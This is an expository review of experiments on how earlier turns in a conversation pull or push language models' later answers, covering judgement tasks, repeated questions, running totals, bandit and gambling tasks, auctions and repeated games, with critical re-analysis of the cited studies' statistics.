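Both studies used batch prompts, which show all the questions at once. In a cumulative chat, the purpose of the test would become clear only gradually, so the model might give its baseline answer to item 1 and a more flattering or more typical answer to item 20. This shift could look like a change of personality during the run. Naming the questionnaire in every independent query, as Salecha and colleagues did, would make the purpose clear from the start without showing the model its earlier answers.

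## Do earlier answers pull the next one towards them or push it away?

An earlier answer *pulls* the next one if it makes a similar answer more likely than the baseline, and *pushes* it away if it makes one less likely. For example, a model that has given account A most of its points in each of the last five rounds might favour A again in round 6 because the earlier answers set a pattern, or it might favour B because A has already received so many. Pulls and pushes can cancel out in an average measure such as the trace that Simhi and colleagues used.

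Experiments have found both effects. Which one occurs seems to depend mostly on whether the model judges different items, answers the same question again or continues a single task.

### Judging different items by one standard

*AMEL* gave 12 models yes/no questions in three areas: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. The models saw each of 63 test items alone and after forced histories of 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions and answers. The answers in these histories were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or split evenly between the two. With ten repeats per condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

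The average score was −0.054, or about five percentage points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives a small effect size (d = −0.17). The paper treats the negative sign as conformity, meaning that the models moved towards the majority answer in the history, but its definition of the score implies that they moved away from it.

The score is the share of target answers after the history minus the share when the model sees the item alone. The target is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two histories. A model that conforms to a mostly "no" history therefore gets a positive score. The last column of the table converts each condition's average score into a change in the share of "yes" answers.

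| History | Target answer | Average score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "No" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half and half | "No" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | "Yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

All three histories made the models say "yes" more often. The increase was about twice as large after mostly "no" answers as after mostly "yes" answers, so the majority answer pushed the next one away. The overall average doesn't show this pattern because it combines falls in "no" answers with a rise in "yes" answers. If every condition is measured in "yes" answers, the average increase is about nine points.

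Other results in the paper suggest that the formula is not a misprint, at least for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. When these models saw the code items alone, their average probability of answering "yes" was 0.13 and 0.14, so the probability of "no" could rise by at most about 0.14. Their scores after balanced histories were −0.30 and −0.45, too large to be rises in "no". The probability of "yes" also went up after both one-sided histories. An appendix lists five harsh comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times when it saw them alone and accepted all ten times after ten mostly negative judgements. The appendix correctly describes their score of −1 as a move away from the history.

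The push is clearest for items labelled ambiguous. The paper's regression implies that "yes" answers to these items rose by about 21 points after a mostly "no" history, 16 after a balanced one and 4 after a mostly "yes" one. Answers to clearly bad items hardly changed.

The earlier items may have set a standard of comparison. All the answers in the histories were accurate, so a history of mostly "no" answers was also a list of mostly bad code, comments or meals, and a borderline item may look better after such a list. Because the answers always matched the items, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require keeping the same items and reversing the answers.

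A standard of comparison may also explain why even balanced histories raised the share of "yes" answers. A further test on the code items replaced the 50 balanced judgements with 50 factual exchanges, such as naming the capital of France. The score moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore came from seeing other items judged, not just from having a conversation history. The models may apply a very strict idea of "ready for use" to code they see alone and relax it once they have seen examples that pass.

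### How far the AMEL results can be trusted

Several of the paper's other findings are about the size of the shift, regardless of its direction. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer with the history differed from its most common answer to the item alone. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals.

The effect was larger where a model was more uncertain. For items that a model always answered the same way when they were presented alone, d was −0.15, and for items with the most evenly split answers it was −0.36. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty and the size of the shift in either direction, but part of this correlation is sampling noise. If a model is evenly split, two sets of ten answers will differ by an average of about 18 percentage points by chance alone.

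After histories of mostly "no" answers, an item's answers moved towards "yes" on average. These histories changed answers 1.52 times as much as mostly "yes" histories did. The paper describes this as a stronger pull from negative history, but the ratio measures only the size of the change, not its direction.

Five earlier judgements had about as much effect as 50, except in a separate measurement of Llama's answer probabilities on the code items, where the probability of "yes" rose by a further 4 to 13 points between 5 and 50 turns. The experiment did not test histories of one to four judgements, so the full effect may appear after a single judgement or may take several.

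The paper also concludes that the position of one-sided answers doesn't matter. Five "no" judgements placed at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn history gave scores of −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 for the same two models. But completely balanced histories of that length averaged about −0.38, so the five extra "no" judgements may have had no effect in any position.

About 7% of the responses could not be read as "yes" or "no", mainly because Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 often gave long, conditional replies. Depending on which of these would have been "yes" and which "no", the overall d could lie between −0.32 and −0.03. Temkit Sid-Ali, the study's only author, also wrote the test items. Five outside raters agreed only moderately on which items were clear and which were ambiguous, and agreed least about code. The data and analysis scripts are public, so others can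 recalculate the direction of the effect for every model.

### Earlier work on relevance scores

An older experiment found the same kind of push. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked four models to score how relevant documents were to a search query, from 0 to 3. (This is a different team from the one that gave GPT-3.5 the points task.) Each prompt began with documents that human assessors had rated either 0 or 3, followed by documents they had rated 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 model gave the later documents lower scores when the first ones were rated 3 than when they were rated 0. People show the same tendency, known as *threshold priming*.

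The larger Llama 2 model was less consistent. Earlier answers pushed later ones away when each part had four documents, had no clear effect when the second part had eight, and pulled later ones slightly towards them when both parts had eight. All four models are now old, but the experiment has an advantage over AMEL because it used the same later documents in both conditions and did not need a baseline without history.

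### Fresh contexts and mixed batches

*AMEL* recommends judging each item in a fresh conversation when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. This advice holds whether earlier answers pull the next one towards them or push it away. If this is too expensive, the paper suggests reserving fresh conversations for the items the model is least sure of.

For everything else, it recommends mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no". But mixing does not return answers to the baseline, because balanced histories shifted them almost as much as mostly "no" histories did. In a test where three models judged all 21 items of an area in one conversation, the average score was −0.116 in mixed order and only −0.015 when the good items came first and the bad ones last.

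The paper still prefers the mixed order because "no" answers did not become more common as the conversation went on. In the sorted order they rose from 7% near the start to 100%, and the paper attributes this rise in its main text to the models' own earlier answers. But the bad items came last, so the same rise would occur with independent queries, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix. A better reason to mix or shuffle items is that any shift caused by the history then affects good and bad items alike, and does not depend on where someone placed them in the list.

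### Answering the same question again

When the same question is repeated, there is no new item to compare with the old ones. In *B-score*, Vo and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 each question 30 times in one conversation and 30 times as independent queries, shuffling the order of the options each time. Each of the 36 questions asked for a random choice, an opinion, an easy fact or a hard fact.

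GPT-4o answered 7 in about 70% of independent queries that asked for a random digit. When asked repeatedly in one conversation, it chose each digit about 10% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes answers more random, only reduced the share of 7s in independent queries to about 40%.

The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer it favoured in independent queries, averaged over questions of each type.

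| Type of question | Independent queries | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from four options | 77% | 29% |
| Opinion | 89% | 68% |
| Hard fact | 68% | 39% |
| Easy fact | Almost always the same answer | Almost unchanged |

The difference between the two shares is the *B-score*:

B-score(a) = P(a in independent queries) − P(a in one conversation).

The B-score for GPT-4o and the digit 7 is about 0.6. Across all eight models, the B-score of the favourite answer averaged 0.41 for random choices, 0.27 for opinions, 0.15 for hard factual questions and 0.06 for easy ones.

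A model can balance its answers because its earlier ones are in its context. GPT-4o and its smaller version could also use each digit nearly equally often when writing 100 digits in a single reply. But equal frequencies don't show that the digits were independent random draws, because counting from 0 to 9 three times would also produce them.

The wording of the question affects how strongly earlier answers push the next one away. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose at random between Trump and Biden, it favoured Biden in independent queries but chose each about half the time in a conversation. When they asked it to vote in an imaginary election, it chose Biden in almost every turn. They interpret a B-score near zero on this kind of question as a sign of a real preference.

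They attribute the change on hard questions to reflection. But repeating a factual question may seem to hint that the first answer was wrong, and the model may switch for that reason. Asking for the fiftieth decimal digit of pi 30 times gives the model no new information about pi. If it spreads its guesses more evenly, it repeats the same wrong answer less often, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

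### Continuing one task

Each answer in a running total should build on the last, so some pull is necessary. But in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, planted mistakes also made new ones more likely. They call this *self-conditioning* and measured it separately from errors that come from simply carrying a wrong total forward.

Suppose the true total is 50, the history gives it as 57 and the next number is −10. An answer of 47 counts as correct, because the model added −10 correctly to the total in the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning follows from how models learn to predict text, since the most plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

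Larger models had little trouble with long conversations, but earlier mistakes still affected their answers. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were the exception, and their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct results in training may make a model less inclined to continue the existing text, or that the model may approach each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the conversation history. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

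The second explanation matters for current models because many of them keep their earlier reasoning by default. If Qwen3 ignored its mistakes because the reasoning behind them was not in its context, a model that keeps its reasoning may be more influenced by its mistakes. The experiment did not test this.

Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, still became less accurate after histories with errors when asked to think step by step, even if those histories contained worked steps. The models copied the format of the history as well as its quality. When the researchers removed the worked steps from earlier turns, the models stopped writing steps, despite the instruction to do so.

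Telling the models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new errors while checking. Showing only the most recent turns worked better. This is possible with a running total, because the last answer contains everything the model needs, but not in a task that depends on details from much earlier.

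### One wrong number or many

A single error can persist without making the model less accurate at each new step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process and number up to 400 records without reasoning. In the basic task, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to one number in the model's own earlier output. In all 20 runs, the model's numbering was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

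The model had kept adding one correctly, but from the wrong starting point. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run. A correct reference point can therefore undo the pull in this kind of task, although Serval did not establish whether one reminder would be enough.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, can also repeat themselves. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents that imitate their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow. In otherwise identical situations, agents imitated themselves more when the context was longer. Sinha and colleagues examined descriptions of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are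 rough because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of judgement.

Replacing the errors in an agent's history with correct answers can hurt its performance. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents midway through filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, after they had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over and were scored on how many of the next few unfinished or wrong squares they got right.

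With the original history, the models got 50% right. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid, accuracy fell to 44%.

The rewritten history contained the right value, so it should have helped if the models were only copying what they saw. They may have taken that square as finished and moved on. The limit of 24 steps could also explain some of the difference, since 80% of the runs with a rewritten history reached it, compared with 60% of those with the truthful note. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the history was the only record of the total, so correcting the text also corrected the total. An agent's actions also change something outside the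 conversation, and editing the text does not undo that change.

### When the direction is hard to predict

Some tasks fit more than one of these descriptions. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while receiving further clues. When a clue contradicted their previous answer, fourteen open-weight models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time, and four leading commercial models did so 15% to 29% of the time. As in the B-score experiment, the question stayed the same, but the models often kept an answer they should have changed. One difference is that each conversation was meant to reach a single correct answer, so the models had no reason to vary their replies.

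Even when the items differ, earlier answers do not always push the next one away. In the personality tests by Sandhan and colleagues, two models copied the planted middle option every time. The planted answers were unrelated to the content of the statements, so the only pattern to learn from the history was the repeated answer. In AMEL and the relevance experiment, the earlier items differed visibly in quality from the current one. Earlier answers may push the next one away when they fit their items and pull it towards them when they do not, but no experiment here varied that fit while keeping the items the same.

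In the points task, the model can apply one rule across twenty-five rounds with different exchange rates. If the researcher repeats the same rates to check whether the model is consistent, those rounds resemble the B-score experiment, and the model may change its split because it has already given that answer. Asking the repeated question as independent queries would show whether the model is still inconsistent when its earlier answers are not in the context.

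## What does history do when each round brings feedback?

A model can answer any round of the points task well without seeing the others, because each question contains everything it needs. But it needs the results of earlier rounds when it has to learn from experience which option gives the most reward. The simplest such task is the *two-armed bandit*, in which a player repeatedly presses one of two buttons. Each button gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player does not know.

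With independent queries, the model is always in round 1. A hundred such queries show which button it favours before it has seen any payoffs. It may favour that button because it comes first in the list. The queries measure the model's starting assumptions but not its strategy, which is its rule for choosing based on past payoffs.

A researcher might want to remove carryover from most of the earlier tasks, but a model needs some carryover to do well in a bandit task. The question there is whether the model correctly interprets the payoffs it has seen.

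### How a lucky draw can lock in the worse button

Suppose button A pays $1 with probability 0.6 and button B pays $1 with probability 0.4. A *greedy* player presses each button once, then always chooses the one with the higher average payoff so far.

| Round | Button | Payoff | A's average so far | B's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $0 | $0 | – |
| 2 | B | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| 3 | B | $0 | $0 | $0.50 |
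| 4 | B | $0 | $0 | $0.33 |

In round 5, the greedy player presses B again, although B has just failed twice. It will never go back to A, because B's average cannot fall to zero after one success, and A's average stays at zero if the player never presses it again. The chance that A fails and B pays at the start is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In those runs, the player earns an average of 40 cents a round for the rest of the game when it could have earned 60.

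Avoiding this takes *exploration*, which means choosing an option in order to learn about it. One well-known rule, the *upper confidence bound*, gives each button a score:

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses. A player who followed this rule would also have pressed B in rounds 3 and 4. But after round 4, A scores 0 + √(2 ln 4 / 1) = 1.67 and B scores 0.33 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 1.29, so this player returns to A in round 5.

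A model that repeats its last choice would also press B from round 2 onwards, so the choices alone do not show whether the model is greedy or copying itself. An experimenter can distinguish the two with a forced history that keeps the four presses but changes the payoffs, so that A paid $1 in round 1 and B never paid anything. A greedy player now presses A, while a copying player presses B again. The remedies also differ. If the script reported what both buttons would have paid in every round, the greedy player would soon discover that A is better, but the copying player would keep pressing B.

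### Options with misleading names

A bad first choice can also persist when payoffs involve no luck. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on bandits with three options. In the simplest condition, the options' payoffs were fixed at 75, 50 and 25. The researchers measured *regret*, the payoff a player loses by not always choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 (always the best option) to 1 (always the worst).

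When the options had random strings such as "f4tjo5" as names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.15 or 0.16, about the same as the upper confidence bound rule. With the names Highest, Intermediate and Lowest in the correct order, its regret was 0.03 or less. When the researchers swapped Highest and Lowest, regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story framing the task.

In a story about recommending clothes, OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 0.00 with the correct names and 1.00 with the swapped ones, so it must have chosen Highest practically every time. The record of payoffs in its prompt made no difference, since independent queries would have produced the same two scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite usually explored enough to find the best option, though its regret reached 0.56 when the names of the clothes suggested the wrong ranking.

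In another experiment, Austin and colleagues forced the first choice and varied only its payoff, from −2 to 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative payoff than after a positive one, so they were not just copying the previous choice. The size of the payoff had no clear effect.

The sign of the payoffs mattered in the full game too. The models generally explored more when the options paid −25, −50 and −75 than when they paid 75, 50 and 25, even though the gaps between options were the same. This may be rational, because a player who doesn't know the range of payoffs may take a loss as a hint that something better is available. But it means a researcher can change how much a model explores just by subtracting 100 from every payoff. The main experiment had only ten runs per condition, so its figures are rough.

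### Full records and summaries

A written history of a bandit task can list every round or give only the totals. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, found that this choice could greatly affect how well a model explores. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best option again after some point in more than 60% of runs, a pattern called *suffix failure*. It explored successfully in only one configuration, which combined a hint to explore, a summary of each option's average payoff, and an instruction to reason step by step.

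*DORA Explorer* (2026) contains a typical summary prompt, with one line per button giving how often the model has pressed it and its average reward. The four rounds in the table above would become "A: pressed 1 time, average reward 0" and "B: pressed 3 times, average reward 0.33".

If each button's odds are fixed, such a summary loses nothing useful, because the order of the payoffs contains no information about the odds. It also removes the string of B, B, B that a model might continue, and the model doesn't have to calculate the averages. But if the odds can change, a summary can hide the change. For example, a button that paid ten times and then failed ten times has the same average as one that alternated throughout.

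Austin and colleagues also summarised the history as average rewards, so OLMo cannot have kept choosing the option called Highest by continuing a visible sequence of choices. If the summary contributed to GPT-4's success, it may have done so by hiding the sequence of past choices or by removing the need to calculate averages. Adding the averages to the full history would help to separate these explanations, because the sequence would still be visible.

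*Mind the (DH) Gap!* gives some evidence that reading a list of outcomes is difficult in itself. Its 20 models and 360 human participants chose between risky options. The prompt either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The experimenters generated these lists, so the model had no earlier choices to copy and could not miss information by avoiding an option.

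The lists still changed the models' choices. Conversational models moved much further away from maximising expected payoff, while the leading reasoning models moved only a little. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models changed a lot. In a fitted model of gains, on a scale from zero (random choice) to 1,000, DeepSeek's conversational model fell from 181 with stated odds to 11 with lists. GPT-5.1 fell from 1,000 to 460, which is still very decisive. People's choices, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected payoff when they saw lists.

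Some of this gap may reflect sampling error in the lists. If the true chance of a payoff is 70%, a random list of 20 outcomes will typically contain between 60% and 80% payoffs, so even a perfect reader could sometimes prefer the other option. A list of 100 is more accurate, and many models did choose more rationally with the longer lists.

### Taking past results out of the prompt

Scientists have begun to use language models to decide which experiments to run next. This resembles a bandit problem with thousands of options and only enough rounds to try a small share of them. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets of published results. In each of ten steps, a model proposed a batch of candidates, such as protein variants or reaction conditions,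 and then received their measured values. The largest dataset had about 159,000 candidates, of which the model could test 100.

The models kept proposing candidates that differed in only a few components from ones already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues call this *context-stickiness*, and it resembles how agents imitate their own earlier actions. Models that reasoned before answering stayed even closer to past candidates than those that didn't, although exploration came up in 92% of their reasoning.

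To test whether the history caused this, the researchers used a version of the task that gave the model a statistical tool. The tool used all results so far to predict the values of untested candidates and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They then removed the list of past candidates from the prompt but kept the tool, so the model could still benefit from earlier results without seeing them directly.

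Without the list, the models tested uncertain candidates much more, about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method that balances exploration against choosing what already looks good. With both the list and the tool, they had moved only about halfway from their usual behaviour to that of the statistical methods that account for uncertainty.

Their scores did not clearly improve. Staying close to known candidates is a good strategy only when the best ones resemble each other. Removing the list seemed to help more on datasets that reward a wide search, but the correlation of 0.6 comes from only seven datasets and has a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.96.

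Part of the change may occur simply because a model that cannot see past candidates has to rely more on the tool's suggestions. Akke and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the models' stated intention to explore also matched their choices better without the list. A stricter test would replace the list with candidates and results from a different run. If the proposals then clustered around those candidates, the text of the history would clearly be responsible.

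Telling the models to explore had no effect on any measure of exploration. In the three-option bandits, however, Austin and colleagues found that such an instruction, together with a warning about the names, made models try significantly more options. The results probably differ because the instruction is easier to follow in a small bandit, where exploring just means pressing an unfamiliar button. With thousands of combinations, the model has to work out which untested ones would be informative, and the tool partly does this for it.

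Context-stickiness also complicates a common test of whether a model uses feedback. Gupta and colleagues (2025), cited by Akke and colleagues, randomly reassigned the results in the history to different candidates and found that the models performed no worse. A model that ignores the results would behave similarly after the shuffle, but so would one that searches near whatever candidates it sees, because the candidates are still there.

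Akke and colleagues found signs that models react too strongly to new results. A rational player cannot predict how its opinion will change next, because if it expected to become more optimistic about an ingredient, it should already be more optimistic. But the models' changes were partly predictable. When they thought highly of an ingredient, their opinion tended to fall at the next step, which suggests that earlier results had pushed it too high.

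### Three forms of memory in a gambling task

Psychologists have long used the *Iowa gambling task* to study how people learn from gains and losses. The player repeatedly draws a card from one of four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card but have such large penalties that they lose money overall, while the other two pay $50 and make money. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, ran the task on four small open-weight models with three forms of memory:

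- In the chat version, earlier rounds stayed in the conversation, along with a short piece of reasoning for each choice.
- In the written version, each prompt listed the earlier choices, rewards and penalties, and the script deleted the messages from each round afterwards.
- In the reflective version, the model also kept short notes on strategy and updated them after reading the last three rounds.

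The study was mainly about emotion, but some runs had no emotional text. For those runs, the table shows the average number of cards from good decks minus the number from bad decks in the first 40 rounds.

| Model | Chat with reasoning | Written history | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 1.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | −5.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | −4.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.7 | −4.0 | 5.0 |

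Written history was the best format for GPT-oss-20b and the worst for the other three. Many of these gaps could be due to chance, because each condition had 18 runs and results varied widely between them. The study's significance tests compare emotions rather than formats. The formats also differ in more than how they present the past. Only the chat version has the model reason before each choice, and the instructions for the reflective notes call for a new plan that "accounts for your mistake", which encourages switching decks.

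In the chat version, Qwen2.5-7B's score was exactly zero in every run, in both the first and the second 20 rounds, and so was its profit. The good decks had different letters in different runs, so the model must have drawn equally from all four, most likely by going through them in order. That would also explain the profit, since ten cards from each deck give exactly zero in the standard version of the task. The model was apparently continuing a pattern in the chat and ignoring the payoffs. It did not do this with a written history, where its score varied from run to run.

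Ho and colleagues define *lock-in* as starting the first time a model chooses the same deck three times in a row. This definition is loose because a player who picks among four decks at random will begin such a streak in round 19 on average, and a player who tries a deck three times and then abandons it also counts as locked in.

Comparing the first 20 rounds with the next 20 gives a better idea of path dependence. For Llama with reflective memory, a run that scored 10 points higher in the first 20 rounds scored only about 2 to 3 points higher in the next 20. Even this link may not come from feedback, because the models strongly favoured certain letters in round 1. A model that favours the letter A will do well in both periods if A is a good deck.

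### History within a block, then a fresh start

Researchers can also keep the history for a short block of rounds and then start a new conversation. Zheng (2025), in *Memory and Generative AI*, did this with eight GPT models, each playing 100 blocks of six rounds. In every round, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. The stock was either good, with a 0.75 probability of paying $10, or bad, with a 0.25 probability. It stayed good or bad for the whole block, but the model did not know which.

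If k of the first n payoffs were $10, the probability that the stock is good is

1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ).

Before any payoff, this probability is 0.5 and the stock's expected payoff is zero. One payoff of $10 raises the probability to 0.75 and the expected payoff to $2.50, which is still less than the bond pays. A second in a row raises them to 0.9 and $4, so a player who maximises expected payoff now buys the stock.

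By round 6, such a player buys the stock in 63% of blocks with a good stock and in under 2% of blocks with a bad one. With independent queries, the same player would choose the bond every time. The researcher would learn that the player prefers a sure $3 to a gamble with an expected payoff of zero, but not that it can tell good stocks from bad.

After every round, Zheng told the models what the stock had paid, even if they had chosen the bond. A model that gave up on the stock after an early loss would still see it recover, so it would not keep making the wrong choice for lack of information, as can happen in the two-button example. It could still repeat its earlier choices regardless of the payoffs.

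The reset was meant to keep the blocks independent of each other while letting choices within a block build on earlier ones. It also kept each chat short enough to fit within the models' context windows. Zheng estimates that each round used about 10,000 tokens, including a picture, so all 600 rounds in a single chat would have taken about six million.

The pictures tested whether unrelated images affect risk-taking. Models were 17.7% more likely to choose the stock after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones. Earlier pictures in a block remain in the conversation, so only round 1 shows the effect of a single picture. Zheng found a consistent effect across rounds, which suggests that the buildup of pictures did not cause it.

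A reset also prevents learning from one block to the next. A person who has played 20 blocks has some experience of how many rounds it takes to recognize a bad stock, while a model starts its 21st block with no more experience than it had in its first. The length of a block should therefore depend on how long what the model has to learn stays the same. Six rounds suit Zheng's task because each block has a new stock. In the Iowa gambling task, the decks stay the same throughout, so a reset after round 20 would erase everything the model had learned about them.

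### Comparing models with human learners

Larger models do much better at the Iowa gambling task than those Ho and colleagues tested. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and 360 people on three psychological tasks, with 120 people per task. The models received their earlier choices and outcomes as a written history. Over 80 rounds of the gambling task, all five models scored higher than the people, and four came close to standard algorithms such as the upper confidence bound.

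In the learning model that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices, the language models relied more on accumulated past payoffs than people did and more consistently chose the deck that looked best. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which have the same expected payoff, but each language model favoured one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rare penalties, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 the one with frequent small penalties.

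The comparison is slightly uneven because the models had an exact record of every round, while people saw each round's result and their total score but had to remember what each deck had paid. Some of the models' advantage may come from better records rather than from learning differently. Giving people the same record, or giving the models only the last few rounds, would show how much.

In the card-sorting task, players have to discover whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. People's errors were mostly random, whereas four of the five models made mostly *perseverative* errors, which means that they applied the old rule after it had changed. Even a perfect player usually makes one such error after each change, because players can only learn of the change by getting an answer wrong. A player who makes few other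 mistakes will therefore have mostly perseverative errors. The models that showed this pattern also got more answers right than people did, so the pattern is weak evidence that their history kept them stuck on old rules.

In the third task, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. They got feedback each round, but it couldn't help them judge the odds, because the prompt always stated how many boxes there were of each colour. People bet more when the odds were better, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their points almost regardless of the odds. That is close to the bet that maximises expected points, but the models could also see their previous bets and may have repeated them. Independent queries that stated only the current score and the boxes would test whether they did.

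In the similar *newsvendor problem*, a seller orders newspapers before knowing the demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If each newspaper costs the seller $3 and sells for $12, the best order is about 225, whatever the demand was yesterday. People still tend to chase demand by ordering more after a busy day. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) reports that over 30 rounds of this task, GPT-4o and two Claude models stayed near the best order, and their orders varied much less than people's. A model that imitated people well would also have to make the mistake of letting past demand affect its orders.

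Their main experiment was an auction with 60 rounds. The player is the seller and sets a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item can be sold. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. The bids are random draws, so the bidders do not react to the seller, unlike the players in a repeated game.

In an average round, 40 people set prices about as varied as an even spread over 34 different prices. The equivalent number for the 40 sellers simulated by GPT-4o was below three. People also raised their prices as the number of bidders grew, while the models hardly raised theirs beyond four bidders.

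Feng and colleagues call the models' strategies more rational. Auction theory supports this in one respect, because the best reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders. But the best price is about 42 for one of the experiment's two bid distributions and about 63 for the other, while the models' average prices were between 16 and 23, further off than the human average of 27. Average profits were almost the same for people and models, so the feedback gave sellers little reason to change a poor price.

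The researchers then gave GPT-4o the first 30 rounds of a person's prices, profits and bids, and asked it to continue. Its prices now had almost the same average and spread as the human prices, and it charged more when there were more bidders. Reversing or shuffling the 30 rounds made little difference. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the model had picked up the person's underlying pattern rather than the order of the rounds.

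But none of those measures depends on how the seller reacted to the previous round. A model could match them all by copying the person's usual prices for each number of bidders, without learning how that person responds to a good or bad result. In one published example, the person suddenly changed strategy in the second half and the model did not. To test whether a model has learned the human response to feedback, the researchers would have to compare how the person and the model change their prices after the same profit.

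## What does history do when the model faces other players?

In a repeated game, the other players can react to what the model does, unlike the bidders in the auction task. An early choice can then affect the rest of a run both because it appears in the model's record and because the other players respond to it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

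| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 8 each | Model 0, other player 10 |
| **Model defects** | Model 10, other player 0 | 5 each |

In a single round, the model earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 5, instead of the 8 each would get if both cooperated. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can respond to each other's past moves.

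The best-known way to do this is *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in round 1 and then copying the other player's previous move. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again earns 10 in the first of those rounds and 0 in the second, instead of 8 in both.

A model cannot play tit-for-tat with independent queries, because its prompt doesn't show whether the other player just cooperated or defected, so the other player can defect every time without risking retaliation. Tit-for-tat needs a record of only the other player's last move, but *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game, needs a record that goes back to the first defection.

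A single early defection can determine how the rest of a run goes. Two tit-for-tat players normally cooperate throughout. If one defects by mistake in round 1, the other retaliates in round 2, the first retaliates in round 3, and so on. Each player then alternates between earning 10 and 0, an average of 5 a round, the same as if both always defected.

### GPT-4 after one defection

Akata and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play ten-round games. Each new prompt contained the rules and a written history of both players' choices and the points each had won. The model replied with a single token naming its choice.

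Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds. Against a scripted player that defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the other nine. The script never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned 90 points this way, compared with the 72 it would have earned by continuing to cooperate. The models also knew that the game would last ten rounds, and standard theory recommends defecting throughout when the number of rounds is known.

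Akata and colleagues changed the names and order of the options and the units of payment, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version. But when they added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again. The same history can therefore lead to different choices depending on the explanation in the prompt.

GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players choose between football and ballet and earn nothing if they choose differently. If they match, the player whose favourite they chose gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often alternate between the two options. Against a scripted player that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating in step with the other player.

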